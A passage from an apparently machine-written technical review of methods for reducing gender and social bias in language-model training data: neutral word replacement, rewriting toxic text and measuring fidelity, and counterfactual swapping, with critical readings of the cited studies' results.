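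A model trained only on fully rewritten text would hardly see "he" and "she", yet its users will write them. Bartl and Leavy accepted this loss in a small experiment and suggest rewriting only some pronouns, or only those that refer to people in general. For example, a developer could leave "she" in a biography of a woman and change "his" in "a doctor should listen to his patients". This would also avoid using "they" for a person who wants to be called "she", which Kotek and colleagues note can be misgendering.

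The loss would also undermine some bias tests. If "he" and "she" almost never appear in a model's training data, comparing their probabilities after "The nurse said that" reveals little about which gender the model associates with nurses.

**One substitute has to fit every context.** Bartl and Leavy acknowledge that they replaced words without regard to the sentence and may have created nonsense. Replacing "cowboy" with "cow herder", for example, would turn "cowboy boots" into "cow herder boots". Replacement can also make a sentence false when gender is the point. "Jeannette Rankin was the first congresswoman" would become "Jeannette Rankin was the first congressperson", which would add a false statement to the training data, because Congress had existed for more than a century before Rankin's election.

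**Names should stay unchanged.** For example, the film *The Postman* should not become *The Mail Carrier*. Bartl and Leavy skipped words inside named entities (the names of people, organisations, works and places). A program usually has to recognise these names, and it will miss some, particularly in text without capital letters.

A replacement list can mistakenly pair a plural term with a singular one. The noun list that accompanies the NeuTral Rewriter pairs "congressmen" with "member of congress" and "usherettes" with "usher". A developer can catch such mistakes by checking that each plural has a plural replacement.

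To check a sample of changes, a reader needs the original sentence, the edited one and the surrounding text. It helps to record separately whether the grammar is correct, whether it is still clear who is meant and whether the statement is still true. The sample has to be fairly large, because even if a reader finds no errors in 300 random changes, the real error rate could still be as high as 1% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). If gender terms make up 3% of a trillion-token corpus and the program changes them all, a 1% error rate means 300 million errors. The reader should also look through some unchanged sentences for terms that the list missed.

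### Replacing a term by a more general one

Some researchers replace a word with a broader category, so they don't need a neutral synonym. Badjatiya, Gupta and Varma (2019) did this in *Stereotypical Bias Removal for Hate Speech Detection Task using Knowledge-based Generalizations* for hate speech classifiers, which can learn to treat a word by itself as evidence of hate. In one of their examples, a classifier gives the word "muslims" alone an 81% probability of being hateful.

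They looked for words with this effect and tried several replacements:

- **A broader word** from WordNet, a database that arranges words in a hierarchy. "Colour", for example, stands above "red". The program climbs the hierarchy until it reaches a word that already occurs in the training text.
- **A word class**, so that "Muhammad" becomes "NOUN".
- **A type of name**, such as "PERSON" or "ORGANIZATION".
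- **An average vector**, which represents the word by the mean of its own vector and those of similar words.

The following results come from artificial sentences about groups such as gay people and Muslims. The bias score is the sum of how far the classifier's accuracy on sentences with each group term differs from its overall accuracy, so lower is better. Accuracy is measured as AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random hateful sentence above a random harmless one.

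| Replacement | Accuracy (AUC) | Bias score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.948 | 2.79 |
| Type of name | 0.945 | 2.89 |
| WordNet, starting at the word's own level | 0.943 | 2.78 |
| WordNet, starting two levels up | 0.958 | 1.63 |
| WordNet, starting four levels up | 0.951 | 2.39 |
| Word class | 0.958 | 1.05 |
| Average vector | 0.971 | 0.63 |

Badjatiya and colleagues conclude that bias falls in proportion to how general the replacement is. The WordNet results do not fit this well, since the score was lowest two levels up and rose again at higher levels. Replacing names with their type did not help, perhaps because few of the group terms are names that the program recognises.

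These results are weak evidence about pretraining. A hate speech classifier only has to produce a label, which it can often do without knowing which group a sentence mentions. A language model has to learn what the words mean and how to use them. If "Muslim" became "NOUN" throughout the corpus, the model would learn to write "NOUN" and learn nothing about Muslims. An ordinary broader word would be less disruptive but would still remove information. "Firefighter" removes only the gender, while "worker" also removes the job. The newspaper sentence might become "The person told people that the worker was hysterical", which no longer says who spoke or to whom.

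Broader words also merge groups that a reader needs to tell apart. If "Catholic" and "Protestant" both became "Christian", a history of the Reformation would make no sense. Generalisation therefore suits a classifier that should ignore group membership, but not a corpus that has to teach a model about the world.

### Word vectors trained from scratch

Of the studies here, only Bartl and Leavy's trained a model from scratch on neutralised text, and it trained word vectors rather than a language model. Using a corpus of about 250 million tokens, they trained one set of vectors on the original text and another on a version in which the rule-based rewriter had replaced pronouns and the 91 listed nouns. They made a third set by "hard debiasing", which leaves the text unchanged and removes a gender direction from the finished vectors.

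They compared the vectors with WEAT, the association test described earlier. The table gives the effect size and the raw statistic, which is the difference between the two groups' summed associations, not divided by their spread.

| Association tested | Raw statistic | Change | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male and female names with career and family | 1.28 → 1.06 | −17% | 1.95 → 1.92 |
| Maths and arts with men and women | 0.26 → 0.23 | −12% | 1.37 → 1.51 |
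| Science and arts with men and women | 0.20 → 0.19 | −5% | 0.86 → 1.04 |
| Stereotyped professions with men and women | 0.97 → 0.76 | −22% | 1.49 → 1.48 |
| Computer science and childcare with men and women | 0.81 → 0.69 | −15% | 1.87 → 1.18 |
| Flowers and insects with pleasant and unpleasant | 1.95 → 1.82 | −7% | 1.51 → 1.44 |
| Instruments and weapons with pleasant and unpleasant | 2.97 → 2.81 | −5% | 1.62 → 1.62 |

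The raw statistic fell in all five gender tests, but the effect size rose in two of them, maths and science. This can happen when the spread of all the words' associations shrinks faster than the gap between the two groups of words. The vectors then differ less in absolute terms, but the groups are more cleanly separated.

The last two rows do not involve gender, yet their statistics also fell, by 5% to 7%. Some of the reduction in the gender tests may therefore be a general effect of training on different text. The 5% fall for science is no larger than the fall for flowers and weapons, while the falls for names and professions are about three times as large. Each version of the text had only one training run, so it is unclear how much these numbers would vary by chance.

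Removing "he" and "she" may also have affected the results. The original WEAT tests for maths and science use these pronouns among their words for men and women. Bartl and Leavy write that their measurements do not depend on the pronouns. But if the word lists still included them, the scores before and after rewriting would be based on different sets of words.

The researchers also tested whether the vectors still revealed gender. They took the 500 words that leaned most strongly towards men or women in the original vectors and trained a classifier to separate the male-leaning words from the female-leaning ones. It was 98% accurate on the original vectors and 96% accurate after rewriting, so almost all of the information remained. This is not surprising, because the text still contained first names and words such as "daughter" and "husband". Hard debiasing reduced four of the five raw gender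 statistics to about zero, but the classifier then separated the words perfectly. Rewriting removed less of the measured association than hard debiasing did, but it did not make the remaining gender information easier to find.

A further test ranked words for occupations and subjects by their closeness to male terms, then by their closeness to female terms. The more the two rankings agree, the less gendered the words are. Agreement rose from 0.47 to 0.56 for stereotyped professions but fell from 0.17 to 0.09 for computer science and childcare. It also fell slightly for arts and science, from 0.51 to 0.50, although the paper's text reports an increase.

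The vectors' agreement with human ratings of word similarity fell by at most 0.01, so most words kept their usual neighbours. This does not show that the sentences kept their meaning, because a corpus could contain thousands of unclear uses of "they" without changing the measured similarity between "car" and "train".

### Fine-tuned language models

The other experiments fine-tuned existing models on neutralised text. For *From Showgirls to Performers*, Bartl and Leavy used about 514,000 tokens of text, keeping only lines where a word had been replaced using the list. They made one version with neutral nouns and another with neutral nouns and pronouns, and fine-tuned GPT-2, Phi-1.5 and RoBERTa on each version for either one or three passes. Each model therefore has one result from before fine-tuning and four from after.

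The table shows the range of those four results on three tests. The CrowS-Pairs column gives the stereotype score. RedditBias compares how well the model predicts stereotyped sentences with different group terms, and a negative value indicates stereotyping. HONEST measures how often the model completes a sentence about a man or a woman with a hurtful word.

| Model | CrowS-Pairs, gender | RedditBias, gender | HONEST, men and women |
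|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 56.9 → 54.2 to 55.0 | −1.28 → −2.01 to −0.77 | 14.0% → 10.1% to 12.4% |
| Phi-1.5 | 55.7 → 50.8 to 51.9 | −1.83 → −2.72 to −2.06 | 7.9% → 8.4% to 12.3% |
| RoBERTa | 60.2 → 49.0 to 56.3 | −0.50 → −2.62 to 0.22 | 3.5% → 1.2% to 4.4% |

The stereotype score on CrowS-Pairs improved in every case, but some gains are small. GPT-2's best result is a net improvement of 7 out of 262 sentence pairs. This would be statistically significant only if at most nine pairs changed in total, and the paper does not report how many did. RoBERTa's best result is a net improvement of 29 pairs, which would be significant unless about 200 or more changed. This is much stronger evidence of a real shift, although picking the best of four results exaggerates its size.

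GPT-2's gain also came from only one of the two kinds of pair in CrowS-Pairs. Some pairs are built around a stereotype, and others around a statement that contradicts one. In GPT-2's best case, the score on the first kind worsened from 53.5 to 56.6, while the score on the second improved from 62.1 to 50.5. This could happen if fine-tuning made the model favour sentences about women in general, whether or not they fit a stereotype.

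Phi-1.5 became worse on RedditBias in all four cases. Its score for stereotypes about LGBTQ people worsened more, from −0.34 to between −2.16 and −2.87. It also produced more hurtful completions about men and women, though usually fewer about LGBTQ people. The three tests therefore give conflicting results on whether the same fine-tuning helped this model.

The study has no control group of models fine-tuned on the same lines without the replacements. Any further training on half a million tokens of news and web text could change these scores, so the neutral words may not be the cause. The researchers did not test whether the models became worse at language, which can also move a stereotype score towards 50.

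Thakur, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Get a Gender Makeover*, did test language ability, and used much less text. They selected the 10 or 100 passages in which BERT's confidence in male and female words differed most, edited the gender words, and fine-tuned BERT to predict the new ones. One method replaced gender words with neutral ones from a list, such as "they" for "he" and "schoolkid" for "schoolgirl". Another named both genders, as in "he or she" and "either girl or boy".

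| Fine-tuning text (Wikipedia) | StereoSet stereotype score | Language modelling score | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3 | 84.2 | 57.3 |
| Neutral terms, 10 passages | 60.3 | 84.0 | 55.5 |
| Neutral terms, 100 passages | 60.8 | 83.6 | 56.5 |
| Both genders, 10 passages | 59.4 | 80.3 | 54.6 |
| Both genders, 100 passages | 58.0 | 78.7 | 54.5 |

Neutral terms had almost no effect on StereoSet and only a small one on CrowS-Pairs. Naming both genders reduced the stereotype scores more, but with 100 passages it also lowered the language modelling score by 5.5 points. Thakur and colleagues attribute the drop to odd-sounding sentences.

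The reported combined score, ICAT, overstates how well the neutral list worked. It rises from 70.3 to 72.2 with 100 passages, but applying the standard formula to the scores in the table gives a slight decline, from 66.9 to 65.5.

The team also warns against extending this kind of substitution to a whole dataset. Their example is "She needs a gynecologist", which becomes "Either he or she needs a gynaecologist". A few such sentences may do little harm in a short round of fine-tuning, but in pretraining the model would learn about medicine partly from them.

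### Neutral words can keep a male association

A language model may not interpret a neutral word neutrally. In *Adapting Psycholinguistic Research for LLMs*, Bartl, Murphy and Leavy (2025) gave models sentences such as "The athletes were waiting on the steps", followed by a sentence that mentioned "some of the men", "women" or "people". After neutral nouns, Qwen2.5 32B gave "men" about three times the probability of "women". Part of this difference may reflect how common the two words are. The model did follow gendered nouns, preferring "women" after "sportswomen".

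Qwen was not trained on neutralised text, so this result does not test the method. But it raises the question of what a model would learn about a neutral word from the sentences where it replaces a gendered one. In Bartl and Leavy's web sample, "spokesman" made up 76% of the combined occurrences of "spokesman" and "spokeswoman". Replacing both with "spokesperson" would leave the surrounding names in place, most of which presumably belong to men. The model could then associate "spokesperson" with men, much as it did "spokesman". A team can check for this by measuring the associations of the neutral words before and after replacement.

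### Languages with grammatical gender

A program can usually replace an English noun without changing the words around it, but German marks gender on nouns, articles and adjectives, so several words may have to change together. A mixed group of vets is traditionally called "Tierärzte", the masculine plural. Writers who want a more inclusive form can use, for example, "Tierärztinnen und Tierärzte", which names women and men, or "Tierärzt*innen", whose asterisk also stands for people who are neither. A German list therefore needs a rule for which form to use, as well as word pairs.

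Bartl and colleagues tested eight such forms on one German model. The model was most likely to continue with a masculine word whatever form came first, although the inclusive forms made feminine and neutral words more likely. They used only plurals, because a singular article already reveals the gender.

French has similar difficulties. *GeNRe* (2025) is a rewriting system that uses collective nouns, which name a group rather than its members, so "les soldats" (the soldiers) might become "l'armée" (the army). The verb then has to change from plural to singular, and the meaning may change too, since "les soldats" can refer to just a few soldiers. Pronouns are another obstacle. Vanmassenhove and colleagues point out that few languages have a settled neutral pronoun like singular "they".

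### The missing test at scale

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have pretrained a large language model on text with neutral replacements. The closest is *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025), which replaced stereotyped pronouns with those of the other gender, rather than neutral ones, in documents that mentioned certain occupations. The team repeated a short stretch of pretraining with these changes from early checkpoints of OLMo 2, using 500 steps for the 1B model and 150 for the 7B. Both models then showed a smaller gap in accuracy between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences.

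This is good evidence that editing words during pretraining can affect a bias, at least briefly, but it does not show that neutral words would have the same effect. Changing "he" to "she" near "engineer" gives the model a new example of a female engineer, while changing it to "they" only removes an example of a male one.

A small version of the missing test would take little compute. Trhlik and colleagues pretrained small BERT-like models on 100 million words in about 30 GPU-hours each, but did not try neutral replacement. A team could use their set-up to pretrain models on the original text, text with neutral nouns, and text with neutral nouns and pronouns, using several random seeds for each. Unlike the fine-tuning studies, this would show what a language model learns when it has never seen the original words. Any promising result would still need to be confirmed in a larger model that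 predicts the next word.

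## Rewriting whole passages, and weighing meaning against bias

Replacing words from a list cannot neutralise "Women are too emotional to lead", because the bias is in the claim rather than in any single word. A language model can instead rewrite the whole sentence, changing the grammar if necessary, but it can also make unwanted changes. A team that uses one therefore has to check fidelity, which is how closely the new text preserves the original meaning.

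### From Wikipedia edits to general-purpose models

Much of this work began with Wikipedia. Under its neutrality policy, editors should not state opinions as facts and should prefer nonjudgmental language. For *Automatically Neutralizing Subjective Bias in Text*, Pryzant, Diehl Martinez and colleagues (2019) collected about 180,000 sentences that editors had revised for neutrality, each paired with its revision. In a sample of 500 pairs, 58% of the edits corrected loaded wording, such as "pilfered from" instead of "based on". Another 25% corrected words that make a claim sound more or less certain, such as "revealing" a conspiracy instead of "alleging" one. Only 12% concerned assumptions about gender, race or other groups, so most of this data is not about social bias.

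One of the pairs shows an advantage of rewriting over using a word list. An editor changed "A lead programmer usually spends his career mired in obscurity" to "Lead programmers often spend their careers mired in obscurity". The plural removes the assumption that programmers are men and avoids the ambiguity of a singular "they".

Pryzant and colleagues trained two systems on these pairs. The first has a detector, which gives each word a probability of being biased, and an editor, which uses those probabilities to rewrite the sentence. The second does both jobs at once. They trained both only on edits that changed or deleted one word, which made up about 30% of the pairs. The systems reproduced the human edit exactly in about 45% of test sentences. Pryzant told Synced (2019) that single-word edits are the simplest form of the problem. Bias that spans several words or sentences takes much more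 context to recognise.

Crowdworkers compared the original and edited sentences, and their ratings showed a trade-off between removing bias and preserving meaning. The two-part system removed slightly more bias than the single system but changed the meaning more, scoring 1.00 versus 0.76 on a scale from 0 (identical meaning) to 4 (totally different). The Wikipedia editors' revisions removed the most bias and changed the meaning most, at 1.13.

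General-purpose models can now attempt the task from a prompt. In *Seeing Like an AI*, Ashkinaze, Guan and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the Wikipedia policy and 200 sentences that editors had found biased. GPT-4 removed 79% of the words that the editors had removed, but only 37% of the words it removed were ones the editors had also removed. It changed about 14 words per sentence, while the editors changed 4. With a simple prompt, adding an instruction to edit only what was necessary raised the share of GPT-4's removals that matched the editors' from 37% to 47%, but lowered the share of the editors' removals that GPT-4 also made from 77% to 67%.

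The same team found that models were poor at deciding which sentences needed editing. The best result was 64% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. These models date from early 2024, and newer ones may do better. A developer still has to measure this step separately, because the biased sentences in a corpus are not labeled.

### Rewriting toxic text for training

Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, use rewriting to clean training data. Their pipeline has four steps:

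1. A prompt asks a language model with 3 billion parameters to turn harmful content into "legal and reasonable content that conforms to human values".
2. While this model writes, a smaller model trained on toxic text identifies words to avoid.
3. The larger model writes 18 versions of each text, three at each of six temperatures. Temperature is a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of words.
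4. A formula ranks the versions by toxicity and by similarity to the original, and the best one replaces the original.

The prompt does not explicitly ask for the same meaning, so fidelity depends mainly on the last step.

The second step compares what the two models would write next. If their predictions differ by an amount δ, the pipeline converts this into a strength α between 0 and 1:

α = ln(1 + δ) / (1 + ln(1 + δ))

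It then selects the tokens that the toxic model favours most strongly compared with the larger model. The number of tokens is α times the size of the vocabulary, with a minimum of 10 and a maximum of half the vocabulary. Each selected token loses part of its score, the number from which the model calculates its probability:

new score = old score − α × |toxic model's score|

If δ is 0.5, for example, α is 0.405 / 1.405 = 0.29. A selected token with a score of 10 in the toxic model then loses 2.9 points, which makes it about 18 times less likely relative to the unselected tokens. When the two models' predictions are nearly the same, α is close to 0 and little changes. The method can steer the writing away from an insult, but it acts on one token at a time and does not separately check the meaning of the finished sentence.

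### Choosing between a cleaner version and a closer one

The ranking formula in the last step is

score = λ(1 − toxicity) + (1 − λ)(similarity)

where λ is a weight between 0 and 1. The toxicity score comes from a classifier called Detoxify. Similarity is the cosine between the embeddings of the two texts, which are vectors that represent a whole passage in the way that word vectors represent a word.

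Suppose candidate A has a toxicity of 0.05 and a similarity of 0.70, while candidate B has a toxicity of 0.30 and a similarity of 0.92. Their scores are

A: 0.95λ + 0.70(1 − λ) = 0.70 + 0.25λ
B: 0.70λ + 0.92(1 − λ) = 0.92 − 0.22λ

The two scores are equal when 0.47λ = 0.22, so A scores higher if λ is above about 0.47 and B scores higher if it is below. Shao and colleagues set λ to 0.5, which gives A 0.825 and B 0.810. The margin is so small that lowering A's similarity from 0.70 to 0.66 would reverse the result.

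Setting λ to 0.5 also does not give the two goals equal influence. If the candidates' toxicity ranges from 0.05 to 0.90 but their similarity only from 0.80 to 0.95, toxicity will decide most of the rankings. A team can avoid this by setting a minimum similarity first, then choosing the least toxic candidate that meets it. A minimum of 0.80 would exclude A whatever the value of λ.

The meaning of the weight can also vary between papers. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Text Detoxification*, train a rewriting model with a reward of λ(non-toxicity) + similarity. With this reward, A scores higher than B only if λ is above 0.88. They compared their model with human rewrites and three earlier systems on 671 toxic sentences.

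| Rewrites by | Classified as non-toxic | Similarity to the original (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| DetoxLLM | 95.4% | 59.2 |
| People | 95.5% | 77.3 |
| Yu and colleagues, using Llama 3.1 8B | 96.0% | 82.4 |
| ParaDetox | 90.3% | 85.8 |
| YOPO | 82.3% | 89.4 |

Among the three earlier systems, the ones that removed more toxicity produced text less similar to the original. Yu and colleagues' model did well on both measures, and they conclude that it preserves meaning better than people do. But the similarity measure may reward reusing the original words, so a person who rephrases the same thought naturally can score lower than a program that deletes one swear word.

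### What the rewritten text did to models

Shao and colleagues applied their pipeline to a hate speech dataset and fine-tuned several models on 640 of the rewritten texts. They then had each model write 25 continuations for each of a set of prompts about social groups. Toxicity probability is the share of prompts with at least one continuation that scored above 0.5 on Detoxify.

For GPT2-XL, an older model, the paper's abstract reports a fall from 0.42 to 0.18, but 0.42 is the score for the best earlier detoxification methods. The untreated model scored 0.54, so the full reduction was larger. The table shows results for prompts about the kinds of group that the rewritten texts covered. Its last column shows accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%.

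| Model | Toxicity probability, untreated | After rewriting by prompt alone | After the full pipeline | MMLU, untreated → full pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 31.8% → 30.8% |
| LLaMA2-7B | 0.59 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 40.9% → 38.6% |
| OPT-6.7B | 0.79 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 34.1% → 32.8% |
| Falcon-7B | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 39.3% → 35.1% |

On the three larger models, the prompt alone produced 79% to 95% of the reduction. A team with limited resources could therefore start with a prompt and add the toxic model only if the results fall short. For GPT2-XL, the prompt alone did little, although that result comes from a separate test with only one candidate per text.

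Shao and colleagues call the effect on general ability negligible. That is fair for GPT2-XL, which lost one point, though its score was not far above guessing to begin with. Falcon-7B lost 4.2 points, or 29% of its lead over guessing. The models' writing changed more. Perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, rose from 17.5 to 21.5 for GPT2-XL and from 7.5 to 18.4 for LLaMA2-7B. The continuations also used a narrower range of words.

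Detoxify both ranked the rewrites and scored the fine-tuned models, so any toxicity the classifier misses would affect the training text and the test in the same way. The team also counted words from a list of "toxic" word stems and found 40% fewer of them in GPT2-XL's output. But the list consists of the most distinctive words in the hate speech dataset, including "black", "jews", "gay" and "white". Part of the drop could come from the model mentioning these groups less often.

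Like the fine-tuning studies of neutral word lists, the experiment provides little evidence about pretraining. The 640 texts contain at most 164,000 tokens, and the models had already been trained on billions of tokens of ordinary web text.

### Asking the model to keep the facts

A simpler method is to ask for fidelity in the prompt. Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Data Refinement*, had Gemini 1.5 Pro rewrite 100,000 pairs of messages from 4chan's politics board, which is notorious for racist and sexist posts. The prompt asked the model to list any true facts in the messages, turn each fact into a question and answer, and then write an inoffensive version that kept the facts and added no opinions. Average toxicity fell from 0.19 to 0.13 on the Perspective API, a widely used classifier. Conversations that Gemini generated from scratch scored 0.14.

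To test whether the facts survived, the team fine-tuned a smaller Gemini model on the rewritten messages and asked it 5,000 of the questions. It answered 92% correctly. This is encouraging, but any model trained on web text could easily answer some of the questions, such as which restaurant serves the Grand Slam menu (Denny's). The questions also cover only the facts that Gemini identified in the first step, so the test would not detect the loss of any fact it missed.

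Rewriting real messages preserved their variety. The average overlap in word pairs between two messages was 0.0037 before rewriting and 0.0038 after, compared with 0.012 for the invented conversations. Replacing toxic pages with newly invented text would produce a much more repetitive corpus than rewriting them.

The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. Jiang and colleagues estimate that rewriting a dataset could take up to about a third of the computation needed to train a model on it, but the developer only has to do this once and can reuse the text for later models. Using a smaller model for the rewriting would also reduce the computation. When the team tested removing personal information, a small Gemini model fine-tuned on 10,000 examples outperformed the large one, but they did not report the same test for toxic text.

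Like Shao and colleagues, they fine-tuned existing models and did not pretrain one on the rewritten text.

### How to measure fidelity

Embedding similarity takes little enough compute to use on a whole corpus, but it can fail to detect when a rewrite reverses a claim. Two passages about the same subject in similar words tend to have similar embeddings, even if their claims are opposite. In one of Shao and colleagues' published examples, the rewrite changes a writer's crude complaint that foreigners make him angry to "Foreigners just don't bother me, please move on."

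The ranking formula can even rank such an error above a faithful rewrite. Suppose the reversed version has a toxicity of 0.02 and a similarity of 0.85, while a faithful but still hostile version has 0.40 and 0.95. With λ at 0.5, the reversed version scores 0.915 and the faithful one 0.775. The faithful version scores higher only if λ is below about 0.21.

Scores also depend heavily on the kind of similarity measured. *Do the Right Thing, Just Debias! Multi-Category Bias Mitigation Using LLMs* (Roy, Khanna and colleagues, 2024) compared a model's rewrites with approved versions of the same sentences. The rewrites scored 3.3 out of 100 on BLEU, which counts shared sequences of words, and 90.0 on BERTScore, which compares embeddings. A reader can't tell from either score alone whether the meaning is right. In Pryzant and colleagues' study, BLEU correlated only 0.16 with human ratings of meaning.

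Checking entailment in both directions is a better test for reversed claims. A second model checks whether the original implies the rewrite and whether the rewrite implies the original. If the first check fails, the rewrite has added or changed something, and if the second fails, it has lost something. The rewrite "Foreigners don't bother me" fails both checks.

This test also flags intended changes. "The fireman left" implies "The firefighter left", but the reverse does not hold, because the firefighter could be a woman. Someone has to decide which losses of meaning are acceptable. Entailment is also a poor fit for insults, threats and orders, which are not true or false. It can also miss a change of tone, because "He finally paid his staff" and "He paid his staff" report the same payment.

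Jiang and colleagues used a quiz to test whether rewrites **preserved facts**. A quiz can show that a name or number survived, but it often misses a change in who believes a claim. In one of their examples, the writer accuses another user of wanting foreigners to overrun the country and destroy its identity. In the rewrite, the other user is "concerned about immigration", which is nearly the opposite view. A question about the country's immigration policy would not detect this change.

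**Human judgement** can catch all of these errors, but people disagree about how much a meaning has changed. In Pryzant and colleagues' study, agreement between raters was 0.65 for fluency, 0.51 for bias and only 0.33 for meaning on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People may also like a rewrite for reasons other than how well it keeps the meaning. Ashkinaze and colleagues' crowdworkers found GPT-4's version more neutral than the Wikipedia editor's in about 70% of comparisons, but they also said that about 40% of both GPT-4's and the editors' rewrites removed more information than neutrality required.

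Reviewers will probably agree more often if they answer narrow questions than if they rate overall meaning. They can check whether the same person makes the same claim about the same people, with the same certainty, and whether the rewrite adds anything. A practical order is to run the entailment test on every rewrite, then have people read the contradictions, followed by a random sample of the rewrites that passed.

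### Four tests of equivalence

These measures can detect a change, but they cannot decide whether a text ought to change. That depends on what the bias consists of.

A **needless gender mark** is the easiest case. The neutral sentence about lead programmers keeps the claim about obscurity and removes the assumption that programmers are men. But the editor also changed "usually" to "often", which weakens the claim for no reason related to gender.

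Removing mentions of a group can lose too much meaning when the group is part of the story. Roy and colleagues built a dataset of 1,507 biased sentences with "perfectly debiased" versions. In their grading example, the speaker was raised by lesbians who often fought and were abusive. A version that calls the parents "same-sex" counts as still biased, while "My parents often fought" gets the best grade. This avoids linking lesbians with abuse, but it also removes a fact about the speaker's family. If a developer applied the rule to every such story, lesbian parents would appear less often in the corpus, and never in stories about family problems.

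When a quotation contains a slur, the word is evidence of what someone did. Suppose a newspaper reports that a mayor called a footballer a racial slur, and prints the word. Rewriting this as "The mayor criticised the footballer" hides the racism, while "The mayor used a racial slur against the footballer" loses only the exact word. The second version is often a reasonable compromise, although a model that never sees the word may not recognise it when a user writes it.

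Models sometimes label a sentence as biased when it only reports someone else's opinion. Ashkinaze and colleagues tested a sentence reporting that an advertisement had called Barack Obama a hypocrite. GPT-4 marked it as biased, on the grounds that it stated an opinion as a fact. Removing "hypocrite" would have made the sentence a less accurate report of what the advertisement said.

A true statement about group differences may need no change. "Women hold 33.0% of chief executive posts in the United States" describes an inequality, which the reader can no longer see if a rewriter removes the group. Roy and colleagues' approach risks this error. They criticise an earlier dataset for leaving racial bias in a sentence about prisons that fail to record the race of Latino prisoners, but that sentence is about missing data on Latinos and would not be useful without mentioning them.

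A rewriter therefore has to separate true statements from false ones, which is why Pryzant and colleagues recommended combining neutralisation with fact-checking. Jiang and colleagues prompt the model to keep true facts, but this does not reliably remove false ones. For example, an abusive post falsely claimed that no left-wing voter in England had supported Brexit. The rewrite repeats the claim in the style of a survey report, which makes it look more trustworthy.

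When the meaning of a text is hostile, rewriting it in polite language leaves the problem in place. One of Shao and colleagues' examples uses a slur to say that Jews are in charge, and the rewritten version is "the Jews have taken control". The rewrite removes the slur but keeps the conspiracy theory, and it hides the hatred that could have warned a reader or triggered a filter.

When a biased sentence is already polite, the ranking formula will tend to leave it unchanged. An unchanged sentence has a similarity of 1, so with a toxicity of 0.02 it scores 0.99 when λ is 0.5, and almost no rewrite can beat that. Changing λ does not solve this, because the toxicity score does not detect politely worded prejudice. Any faithful rewrite of "Women are too emotional to lead" keeps the claim, so a developer can remove the bias only by changing the meaning, whether by deleting the claim, contradicting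 it or attributing it to someone.

### Does softer wording remove the harm?

The case for rewriting is strongest when the alternative is deleting whole documents. An abusive post can contain useful information about engines or elections, and Jiang and colleagues' quiz suggests that much of it can survive rewriting. Insults and threats also do harm whatever claim accompanies them, so a model that stops producing them is better for its users. Evidence from fine-tuning suggests that rewritten text can help achieve this with a small to moderate loss of general ability.

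Critics can reply that softer wording hides prejudice without removing it. In another of Shao and colleagues' examples, the writer threatens to stab the members of a Muslim family. In the rewrite, the writer wants to "intervene harshly" on seeing the family, and their religion is no longer mentioned. A reader could not tell that the original was a threat of religious violence. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that their model handles implicit toxicity poorly and that people could use such systems to hide harmful intent from moderators.

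Rewriting can also remove criticism of prejudice. In one example that Yu and colleagues put in a prompt to show models how to rewrite, the original text is an accusation that the Catholic Church is more welcoming to unrepentant rapists than to a married gay person. The sample rewrite is "The church is full of unrighteous people", which replaces the accusation of discrimination with a vaguer attack on the church's members.

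The fine-tuned models show a similar pattern. Shao and colleagues prompted them with the claim that women who have sex with trans women are gay and ought to say so. One continuation from OPT-6.7B adds "don't pretend otherwise", and one from Falcon-7B calls women who don't say so "hypocritical". One from GPT2-XL includes "according to this perspective", which at least marks the claim as an opinion. These few examples show that a continuation can avoid insults and still affirm a hostile premise.

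The results so far support the first position for toxicity, but the second remains largely untested. Neither Shao and colleagues nor Jiang and colleagues tested their models on a stereotype benchmark, so their experiments cannot show whether social bias fell. The BabyLM experiments did measure bias after pretraining, and rewriting reduced it less than removal did.

Developers can rewrite a passage when its harmful wording can be separated from its content, as with an unnecessary gender marker or an insult in a factual post. Quotations and true statements about groups usually need protection from rewriting. If the claim itself is prejudiced, removing the sentence or adding context is more honest than rephrasing it. Developers should keep each original linked to its rewritten version, with restricted access if necessary, so that later reviewers can see what the text said.

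## Swapping group terms and removing text

Neutral replacement removes group terms from a text. Counterfactual augmentation keeps them but balances how often they appear, by adding copies of sentences in which "he" becomes "she" and "king" becomes "queen". Filtering deletes unwanted sentences or pages. Researchers have pretrained small models from scratch on augmented text and on filtered text, so the evidence for these two methods is more direct than the evidence for neutral replacement.

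### How a swap works

Counterfactual augmentation comes from Lu, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing*. If D is a dataset of texts x with correct answers y, and c is the swap, then

augmented D = D ∪ {(c(x), y) for every (x, y) in D}

The answer might be which person a pronoun refers to. It stays the same in the copy, because it should not depend on anyone's gender. A language model's training text has no separate answers, so the copy is simply more text to predict. The procedure has five steps:

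1. Look up each word in a two-way list of pairs, such as "actor–actress".
2. Exchange it for its partner.
3. Use the grammar of the sentence to decide whether "her" becomes "him" or "his".
4. Leave a word alone if it refers to someone the text names, so that "Queen Elizabeth" does not become "King Elizabeth".
5. Add the new sentence to the corpus and keep the old one.

A simpler version omits steps 3 and 4. With the published list, the newspaper sentence gains this copy:

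> The chairwoman told newsmen that her secretary was hysterical.

The list lacks "newsmen", so the swap is incomplete. The copy also doubles the number of hysterical secretaries, as noted earlier.

Swapping group terms can address biased statements that a list of neutral replacements would leave unchanged. For example, if "Men are too emotional to lead" is added alongside "Women are too emotional to lead", the pair no longer links the trait to one gender. However, the training data then contains two false generalisations instead of one.

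Some pairs on the list are poor. "Manager" is listed as the male counterpart of "manageress", so "The manager said she was late" becomes "The manageress said he was late". The list also pairs "governor" with "matron".

### Copies, substitutions and names

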